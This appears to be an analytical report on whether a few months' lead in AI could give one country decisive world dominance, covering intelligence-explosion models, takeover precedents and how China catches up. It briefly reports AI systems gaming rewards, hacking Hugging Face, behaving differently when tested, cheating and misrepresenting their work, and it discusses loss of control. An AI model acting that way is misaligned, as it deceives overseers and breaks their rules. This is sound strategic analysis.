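One way to estimate the size of the prize is to infer it from how hard countries and companies race. Gan does something like this for companies. He assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, and calculates how sensitive the prize must be to arrival times for that to make sense. His result is only as reliable as that assumption. Competition can also be intense without a winner-take-all prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no such prize, rivals push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

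Countries might also race because they are mistaken about the prize. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in RAND exercises about a sudden breakthrough in AGI, participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response. Governments that share this belief could start a race even if the prize does not exist.

Several of the models also assume a finish line. Abraham and colleagues treat AGI as "a one-time event" that ends the game, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that in reality the loser might keep trying to build its own superintelligence. If the loser succeeded a year later, the winner would have gained a year's lead and whatever it had made permanent in that time. The prize would be close to winner-take-all only if the winner could make a great deal permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that it could,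 arguing in *Against racing to AGI* that even the first country to build AGI may be less likely than it seems to gain the power to take control over others.

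## The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Coming first would be worth most if the winner could use its AI to take control of everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this ability a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his definition, which is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A country could meet this definition without ever using its advantage.

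### The lead and the leap

Bostrom considered rival AI projects run by companies or governments. He reasoned that the outcome depends on how the leader's head start compares with the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead and the transition takes one month, it reaches superintelligence five months before its rival starts the transition. If the transition takes ten years, the two projects go through nearly all of it at the same time.

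Bostrom expects progress to accelerate after a crossover point, when AI starts doing most of the work of improving AI. A lead of a given length then contains more improvement. *Superintelligence* argues that this makes the leader more likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", where "takeoff" is Bostrom's word for the leap. A lead of a few months might then give the leader time to stop every rival and establish what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

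Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff was likely but could not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a group reading Bostrom's book, calls this one of the book's most controversial arguments and disagrees with it.

### Aschenbrenner's national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument about countries in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he says a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but that nothing could make up for falling behind in superintelligence. He argues that the leader would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing weapons day and night.

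Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. Yet the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

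On those figures, military technology would advance at least ten times as fast as it did in the twentieth century, so a three-year lead would equal thirty or more years of progress at the old rate. A one-year lead might equal only a little over ten years, well short of the gap he sees in the Gulf War. Iraq also lost for reasons other than old equipment. It fought almost alone, it depended on other countries for its advanced weapons, and its army had been bombed for more than five weeks before the ground war began.

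Aschenbrenner thinks even a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. In his view, the first superintelligences might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone, even before they were widely deployed. He also claims the advantage would be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction could slow progress, but he says a decisive advantage would not require "godlike advances".

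### The premises

To get from a lead in AI to one country's domination of the other, the argument needs seven premises:

1. One country reaches a critical level of AI capability first.
2. The gap between its AI and its rival's then grows.
3. The rival cannot catch up in time.
4. The leader can turn its AI capability into usable power, such as weapons, intelligence or industrial output.
5. That power overcomes the rival's defences, including its nuclear weapons.
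6. The leader is willing to use it.
7. The AI does what its owner wants.

A faster leap makes some of these premises easier to believe and others harder. If the leap takes a month, the rival has almost no time to catch up. But the leader also has little time to act before the rival makes the same leap, and factories cannot produce millions of drones or missile interceptors that quickly. Hacking might work at that speed, but the robot factories that Aschenbrenner also describes would need a lead of years.

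A country with a decisive strategic advantage would dominate its rival only if it chose to use that advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", in which the leader uses threats or military force to stop every other AI programme. In a passage the paper quotes, Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence, and in return the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits. If both sides kept the deal, the result would fall well short of complete world domination, although China would have to trust American goodwill. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building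 its own, which gives some reason to doubt that a leader would go further than such a deal.

The argument assumes, without support, that the AI will do what its owner wants. Amadori and colleagues identify this assumption as the main difference between people who expect one country to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Current systems give reason to doubt it. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the company Hugging Face, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They add that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that the leader may have to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its AI safer. *Against racing to AGI*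 points out that the same explosion that would put the leader further ahead would also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. A country that lost control would not have a decisive advantage, even if its AI did.

### Is one step ahead enough?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader would be far enough ahead, even if its AI obeys. They imagine AI developing through numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to believe that AI at some level will give its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. But development may be more continuous, so that AI at level 30 might defeat a rival with AI at level 15 but not one with AI at level 29.

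People often compare future AI with present-day armies, which this continuity objection shows is a mistake. Aschenbrenner may well be right that "pre-superintelligence militaries would become hopelessly outclassed", but China's army would be one of them only until China had superintelligence too. A country six months behind would be defending itself with AI that had been the world's best six months earlier.

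Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give reasons to think a fifteen-level lead would be hard to get. Diminishing returns could make advancing the frontier harder than catching up with it. The follower might steal the leader's model, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. Military strength may depend mainly on the number of weapons, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to mass-produce them soon. They consider none of these points conclusive and claim only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing suggest.

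The faster AI progresses, the more steps a six-month lead contains. Someone who expects a decisive advantage can therefore agree that no single step will be decisive, but argue that the leader will be many steps ahead.

### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had already made this reply in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with no sudden jump and with many projects contributing. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

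He begins by claiming that, on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. For instance, he gives the Germany of 1939 roughly a 90 per cent chance of beating the whole world of about 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth takes between about four months and three years, and technology companies often have leads that long.

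Kokotajlo argues that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. The leader can use the ideas that others publish as well as those it keeps secret, so it can have access to more ideas than anyone else while producing only a small share of them. He expects leading companies to "go quiet" for this reason. In his example, the leader is six months ahead when progress is already very fast, and he equates this lead with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. His own assumptions imply only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to be worth thirty years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution.

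A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a bigger mistake. "My original argument was wrong", he wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 100 secret ideas, and the follower can discover 100 ideas a year, the leader is a year ahead. If AI then makes everyone ten times as productive, the follower can discover those 100 ideas in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas. Faster progress therefore makes each month of lead harder to keep as well as more valuable.

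Whether the leader can keep its lead depends on how much of its progress is private. Kokotajlo compares the competing projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap remains three seconds. Similarly, if each project relies only on its own secret ideas, the lead in ideas grows while the lead in time stays the same. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if most of the acceleration came from a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

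The corrected argument still partly answers the continuity objection. Gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage if the leader made much of the progress itself and kept it secret. Kokotajlo guesses that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company, but he gives no supporting calculation.

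A country could meet this condition more easily than a company, because American companies could learn from each other as long as China did not learn from them. Christiano told Kokotajlo that a decisive advantage was plausible for major nations, though not for corporations. But secrets are also harder to keep across a whole country. Kokotajlo notes that England passed laws during the Industrial Revolution to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out anyway. He argues that an AI project leaks less than an entire economy. That is plausible for a single laboratory, but less so for an industry that sells its best models to the public, because competitors could see that OpenAI's approach to o1 worked once the model was on sale.

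### The conquistadors

A lead much shorter than thirty years may be enough. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that small forces have sometimes conquered large parts of the world with technology only somewhat better than their enemies'. He wanted to show that a small AI could take over the world, but the cases also matter for a race between countries because they seem to show that a modest edge can be decisive.

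Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés entered the city as a guest, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. An uprising drove the Spaniards out, but they returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies who wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and they won.

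Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he reached the still larger Inca empire in 1532, in the middle of a plague and at the end of a civil war. He arranged a meeting with the emperor, ambushed his retinue and took him hostage. The Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors, but took decades to secure the whole empire.

Afonso de Albuquerque fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. From 1506 he set out to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade, and Kokotajlo judges that he had largely succeeded by 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. He had help from local allies, but not from plague or civil war.

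Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology and much more experience of this kind of conquest. The Portuguese had been seizing ports around Africa for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, it could overwhelm its rivals as completely as the Spaniards did the Aztecs. If Kokotajlo is right that the Spaniards' technology was not overwhelming, a country might not need overwhelming technology to defeat its rivals that completely.

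Matthew Barnett objected in a comment on Kokotajlo's article that smallpox and other European diseases were the main reason for the conquests in the Americas, noting that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might apply only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the concession after reading three history books. He says in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion has not changed. But Cortés and Pizarro both fought empires that epidemics were severely disrupting, so it is hard to know how they would have done otherwise.

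Albuquerque is a better precedent, because he won without an epidemic against enemies with similar weapons. However, he wanted ports and never tried to conquer China or the Ottoman Empire. When Portuguese ships fought the Ming navy off the Chinese coast in 1521, they lost. None of Kokotajlo's cases therefore involves someone using a small technological lead to conquer a great power. The Aztecs and Incas had no steel armour, horses or guns, so they were not one stage behind the Spaniards in the same line of technological development.

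The United States and China are also much harder to surprise. Cortés had taken an emperor hostage thirteen years before Pizarro did, but the Incas apparently hadn't heard about it. American and Chinese companies study each other's models as soon as they come out, and both governments have large intelligence services. The Aztecs could not learn to make cannons in two years, whereas Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months. The conquerors also relied on local allies, and Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that took Tenochtitlán. Neither superpower is an empire of resentful city-states that a foreign power could lead in revolt.

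Kokotajlo acknowledges that no country gained a decisive strategic advantage during the Industrial Revolution, because at least a few were always at the frontier and kept each other in check. This suggests that rivals who watch each other closely rarely let one of them get thirty years ahead. It does not refute his claim about thirty-year leads, since none of those countries ever had one over the others.

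Governments can watch a rival closely and still misunderstand what they see. The Incas concluded early on that the Spaniards were ordinary men, but their emperor walked into the ambush anyway. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which would give the leader more time. But if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, they think a nuclear-armed state might risk war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Cortés faced no such danger at home, because the Aztecs could besiege him in Tenochtitlán but could not attack Spain.

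## Whether self-improving AI would widen a small lead

A country that is a few months ahead in AI can gain a decisive strategic advantage only if its AI pulls away from its rival's. The usual reason to expect this is recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, counts a widening capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of self-improving AI, because it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. How wide the gap becomes depends on how much AI research speeds up before it meets a limit.

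### The feedback loop

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software, meaning the algorithms, data and methods that turn computing power into capable AI. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use better software almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. The loop has four steps:

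1. A company gives part of its research to AI systems.
2. These systems find ways to make their successors more capable or cheaper to run.
3. The company puts the successors to work on research. Cheaper systems let the same chips run more of them, and more capable systems take over work that only people could do before.
4. The larger and better workforce finds the next improvements sooner.

Older technologies have had similar feedback loops. For example, engineers use computers to design better computer chips. But people have still done most of the work, so better tools have sped up only part of the process. AI might eventually do nearly all the work of improving AI.

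The automated workforce could be far larger than the thousands of people that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of a word). Models generate about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, if AI matched top researchers and cost no more to run than today's models, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 20 million top researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

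### When the loop accelerates

Even 20 million researchers might not make progress accelerate, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Acceleration depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the work. Economists measure this with the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. A doubling of software means the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

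Suppose the first doubling of software takes a year and AI does all the research, so each doubling also doubles the workforce. If the returns are 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, which the doubled workforce finishes in another year. If the returns are 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times as much research and takes eight and a half months. If the returns are 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes two years.

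| Returns to research | Research needed for each new doubling | Length of the first three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times the last | 12, 24 and 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times the last | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times the last | 12, 8.5 and 6 months |

Progress therefore accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this test in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the returns were between 1 and 4 and concluded that an explosion was plausible. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden added estimates of how much full automation would speed up research at first and how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

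Other researchers have used the history of particular fields to estimate the returns. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied several areas of AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares these figures with Tadepalli's own estimate, based mainly on how quickly AI has become cheaper to run.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
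|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. The true returns could be lower than these studies suggest, because companies were adding computing power quickly in the years studied, and some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. The true returns could also be higher, because most of the studies leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research effort by the number of authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way.

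### How far above the threshold?

How far the returns exceed 1 matters a great deal. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results and find that each doubling of software would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

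Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 is also above the threshold, but on the simple assumptions of the first table, each doubling would take about 96 per cent as long as the last. Software efficiency would have to double about 51 times before progress was ten times as fast, which would take more than seven years. That many doublings would multiply efficiency by about two quadrillion, so software would probably reach a limit long before then. Returns slightly above 1 would technically produce an explosion, but it might barely widen a lead of a few months.

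Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency, which the usual models combine. In his model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In the usual models, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. He finds this implausible, since it implies that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

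AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but people still have to do the rest of the research before it is complete. AI that becomes more capable without becoming more efficient can do more of the tasks, but the company has to spread the same chips more thinly across them.

Capability seems to be improving fast enough. METR measures it by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. AI has become roughly 2.5 times as efficient each year, only slightly outpacing the research staff of frontier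 companies, which has grown by a factor of about 2.4.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli simulated 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both kinds of improvement were fast enough for an explosion in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data mostly about the past. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, but one occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth where it grew fastest.

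### What acceleration does to a lead

Suppose both countries follow the same path, with the follower always L months behind. If the leader's capability at time t is f(t), the follower's is f(t − L). The capability gap, f(t) − f(t − L), is the progress the leader made in the last L months, which equals L times the leader's average pace over those months. The gap therefore grows when progress speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, even though the lead time stays the same.

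For example, suppose we measure progress in months at the old pace, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader then automates most of its research and progresses four times as fast. The follower continues at the old pace until it reaches the same threshold six months later, then speeds up too. Suppose also that progress stops at 60 on this scale.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap |
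|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | −3 | 15 |
| 6 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 12 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| 15 | 60 | 36 | 24 |
| 18 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 21 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The gap quadruples in the first six months, then stops growing because both countries are moving at the same speed. The leader reaches the ceiling after 15 months, and the follower catches up six months later. Once the leader has stopped, a follower on the same path closes the gap in L months, however large it is.

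If the pace kept doubling every six months and there were no ceiling, the gap would grow to 48 after a year and 96 after a year and a half. But if the returns to research were below 1, the lead would lose value even without a ceiling. In the first table's example with returns of 0.5, a six-month lead is worth half a doubling during the first doubling, a quarter during the second and an eighth during the third.

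Chan and colleagues' central figures give a more realistic version of this example. Suppose two companies fully automate their research six months apart, and both accelerate at the estimated rate. When the leader is going ten times as fast as today, its lead is worth roughly 25 months of progress at today's pace. Its software is then about 50 times as efficient as the follower's, compared with about 2.5 times before the acceleration. But in this model, progress becomes infinite about two months later. That is impossible, so we cannot tell how large the gap would be without knowing what stops the process.

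Acceleration does not give the leader more time to be careful. If the leader paused for six months at any point in these examples, as Aschenbrenner suggests it might have to for safety, the follower would catch up.

Whether the gap grows also depends on how we measure capability. Ord illustrates this with chess ratings. Chess programs have gained a roughly steady number of rating points a year, but because each extra point multiplies a player's odds of winning, their odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. If two programs each gain 100 points a year and one is a year ahead, the leader always scores about 64 per cent against its rival, however strong both become. Yet the gap between their odds against a fixed opponent grows without limit. For a contest between two countries, the chance of beating the rival seems the more useful measure, but nobody knows how to convert AI capability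 into that chance.

### When the leader has more chips

The two countries might not follow the same path, because the size of the automated workforce depends on computing power as well as software in the equation Ord takes from the economics of research. A trailing country with half as many chips as the leader can run only half as many AI researchers, even with equally good software.

Suppose the leader takes a year to get from automated research to some later level of capability, and the follower has half as many researchers. If half the researchers make progress half as fast, the follower needs two years to get there, and a six-month lead grows to 18 months. The effect is smaller if large numbers of researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce raises the pace by only 41 per cent, the follower takes about 17 months, and the lead grows to about 11 months.

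This is the best argument that self-improvement would put the US further ahead in time as well as in capability, because American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. But it assumes that the follower has to make every discovery itself. A follower that could copy the leader's software would not need to run as many AI researchers of its own.

The follower could also overtake the leader if the leader's approach stalled early and the follower was using a different one. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stall well below the limits of intelligence because of the training data, the type of algorithm or flaws in the AI that started it.

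### Scarce computing power for experiments

Millions of AI systems doing research would still have to share the chips they use to test ideas. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms alone would not solve this problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

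But experiments may not have to grow that much. Researchers already predict how a large model will perform by extrapolating from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. They might also find improvements that need no experiments at all. A method that works in a small model, though, may not work in one thousands of times larger. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed.

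Tadepalli's simulations do not help here, because his model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power they need for experiments and training. His 49 per cent therefore applies only if neither experiments nor training is a bottleneck. If experiments turn out to be the main constraint, progress will accelerate less, but the country with more chips will have a larger share of it.

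### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion depends on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Rendall and colleagues consider the paper perhaps one of the two strongest pieces against the idea.

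The estimates of returns already account for ideas becoming harder to find. Returns of 1.5 mean that the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. This answers the claim that diminishing returns must stop an explosion, but Thorstad is still right that the assumption needs better support. All the estimates come from periods of ordinary growth. The equations have a good record only for economies growing by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested them on a workforce that multiplies by ten in a few months.

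Ord adds that even excellent measurements would not settle the question. Returns could be above 1 today and below 1 next year, or the reverse, so nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a short stretch of data. He still treats returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also watching how the returns change over time.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* raises a less mathematical version of the same worry. It expects AI to become central to AI development, but with more repetition and waste as companies add AI agents and computing power. It predicts that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential. If this is right, a six-month lead will still amount to only six months of progress.

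### Training time

Ord himself emphasizes generation time, the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop. He illustrates why it matters with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI designs computer chips, and each generation of chips doubles the speed of the AI that designs the next. If the first generation takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would occur within four years, and AI would become infinitely fast.

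This works only if the generation time keeps shrinking towards zero. If it cannot fall below some minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations can fit in any period, and progress cannot become infinite. Ord thinks there probably is a minimum. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own work, take only seconds, but they are likely to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Training a frontier model from scratch can take three months or more.

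Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient methods could shorten training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much either approach could reduce the delay. They found no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back an explosion.

In the scenario Ord considers plausible, research progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, settles at a very fast but steady rate of growth when the generation time reaches its minimum, and eventually levels off near a ceiling. By the lag formula, a six-month lead would gain value during the acceleration, hold its value during the steady period, and lose value as progress levelled off. A leader hoping to turn its lead into power would have to do so before the follower levelled off too.

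A minimum generation time also limits how many generations ahead the leader can be, which matters if a single generation is not decisive. If each generation takes three months, a six-month lead is two generations. For that lead to equal fifteen generations, like the gap between the level-30 AI and its level-15 rival in *Against racing to AGI*, each generation would have to take 12 days. But a lead can still be valuable if the loop is slow. Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. A six-month lead would then equal five years of progress at the old pace.

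### AI doing AI research in 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the leading companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. They also describe an automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

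Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research AI has taken over. Its staff divided the company's work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By this measure, the share of the work that Claude "leads", with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Outsiders can't check these figures because Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

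A share of 26 per cent does not imply a large acceleration. Even if AI did that part of the work instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps people with the other tasks, so the real figure could be higher. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks OpenAI's results on real research tasks have stayed flat.

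A figure for the share of tasks AI does can also hide weaknesses in current systems. Chan and colleagues note that these systems sometimes cheat, disobey instructions or misrepresent their work. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI is speeding up the company's work, but that none of its systems can yet design a successor without human help.

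*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, comes closest to directly testing whether the loop can sustain itself. According to Chan and colleagues, it finds that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Two of the economists are more cautious in a note that METR (2026) published. They call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say the most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and computing power, but they don't rule out a long and rapid one.

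Researchers in the field are also divided, according to the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Their disagreement is easier to understand because the evidence is changing quickly. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from recent trends that AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. AI had not doubled the pace of research by September 2026, but that will not reassure someone who expects the trend to continue.

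Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45 per cent of his model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than everything else in it combined. Companies know how quickly their own models are becoming more efficient, and METR's two economists want them to publish more about how AI affects their research. Until they do, a rival government will find it hard to tell whether the leader is still six months of progress ahead or already two years.

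## How a follower catches up

A follower does not have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, train on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal a model. These methods can help it do more with the chips it has, but they don't give it more chips, which Chinese companies badly need. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A copied method narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than it helps the leader. For example, a method that doubles what every company can do with a chip would leave a tenfold disadvantage in compute unchanged.

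### What each route transfers

A follower could overtake the leader only by making its own discoveries. A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and DeepSeek has found several. Companies also risk less when they try a new method in a small training run. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a company with few chips can test fewer ideas. Some of the best ideas, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more computing power in larger training runs. Epoch AI therefore thinks that companies with less computing power probably innovate more slowly, if anything.

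Published research lets a follower learn the leader's ideas, and the leader can learn from the follower's papers too. Sometimes a hint is enough. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it from limited information. But papers leave out tacit skill, such as knowing which settings work in a very large model, and the follower has to work this out by experiment. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying does not supply everything they need.

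Tacit skill moves when people change jobs. An engineer who has rescued a failing training run can do it again for a new employer, although she can't take the chips with her and her knowledge will soon be out of date. So far this has probably helped the United States more than China. American companies pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. That may be changing, as The Next Web (2026) reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 per cent since 2017, though this doesn't show that researchers already there are leaving for China.

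A follower can copy a stronger model's skills by asking it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers, a method often loosely called distillation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for companies with few chips to keep up, and guesses that it makes their compute go several times further. If it let each chip do the work of four, a tenfold disadvantage in compute would shrink to two and a half times.

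However, distillation works less well when the student is much smaller than the teacher. When DeepSeek's R1 taught a model of similar size, the student scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 80 per cent. A student about a twentieth of that size scored 29 per cent. Imitation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, so the follower still has to build that training itself.

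A follower can also download a model if its developer has released the weights, which are the numbers set during training. An open-weight model gives the follower a finished system to run and adapt, but not the data or skill to train the next one. The best open-weight models in 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so open release helps Chinese companies learn from each other, and American companies learn from them, more than it spreads American advances to China.

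A follower could steal a closed model and run it as it would an openly released one. Theft is the only route that could cut the lag to almost nothing overnight, because the follower would not have to train anything. If the stolen model could do AI research, the follower would also gain automated researchers, though only as many as its own chips could run. The advantage would last for one generation of models unless the follower could steal again or learn to train a successor. Outsiders might never know about the theft, since a government that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep it secret.

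### How far behind is China?

Besides Epoch AI, two government bodies have measured the lag. In April 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, compared V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with closed models on hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has a newer figure for hacking, from October.

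| Source | Period | What it compares | Lag in months |
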